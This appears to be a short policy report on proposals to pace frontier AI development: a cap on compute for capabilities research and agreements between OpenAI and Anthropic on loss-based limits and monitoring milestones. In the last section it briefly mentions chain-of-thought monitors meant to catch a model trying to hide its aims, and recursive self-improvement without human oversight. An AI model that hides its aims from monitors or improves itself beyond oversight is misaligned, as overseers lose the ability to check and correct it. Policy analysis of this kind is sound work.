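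*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting AI capabilities research itself. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap on the share used for capabilities research would shift compute to safety work and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. Unlike a loss limit, the cap would slow the accumulation of new methods. But agents are learning to do more with each experiment, so a fixed share of compute would probably yield more discoveries over time.

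### What the companies have agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, and both want loss to be one measure among several. Pachocki would make progress depend on better monitoring, and Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures, and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Altman has connected the proposal to the White House Accords, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

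They have not settled the level of the first limit, the test text, or the other measurements. The milestone is also vague, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitors could mean anything from a promising prototype to a method that reliably catches a model trying to hide its aims. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that going further is safe. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 7 December, "We must establish a stopping point", but neither company has committed to one.
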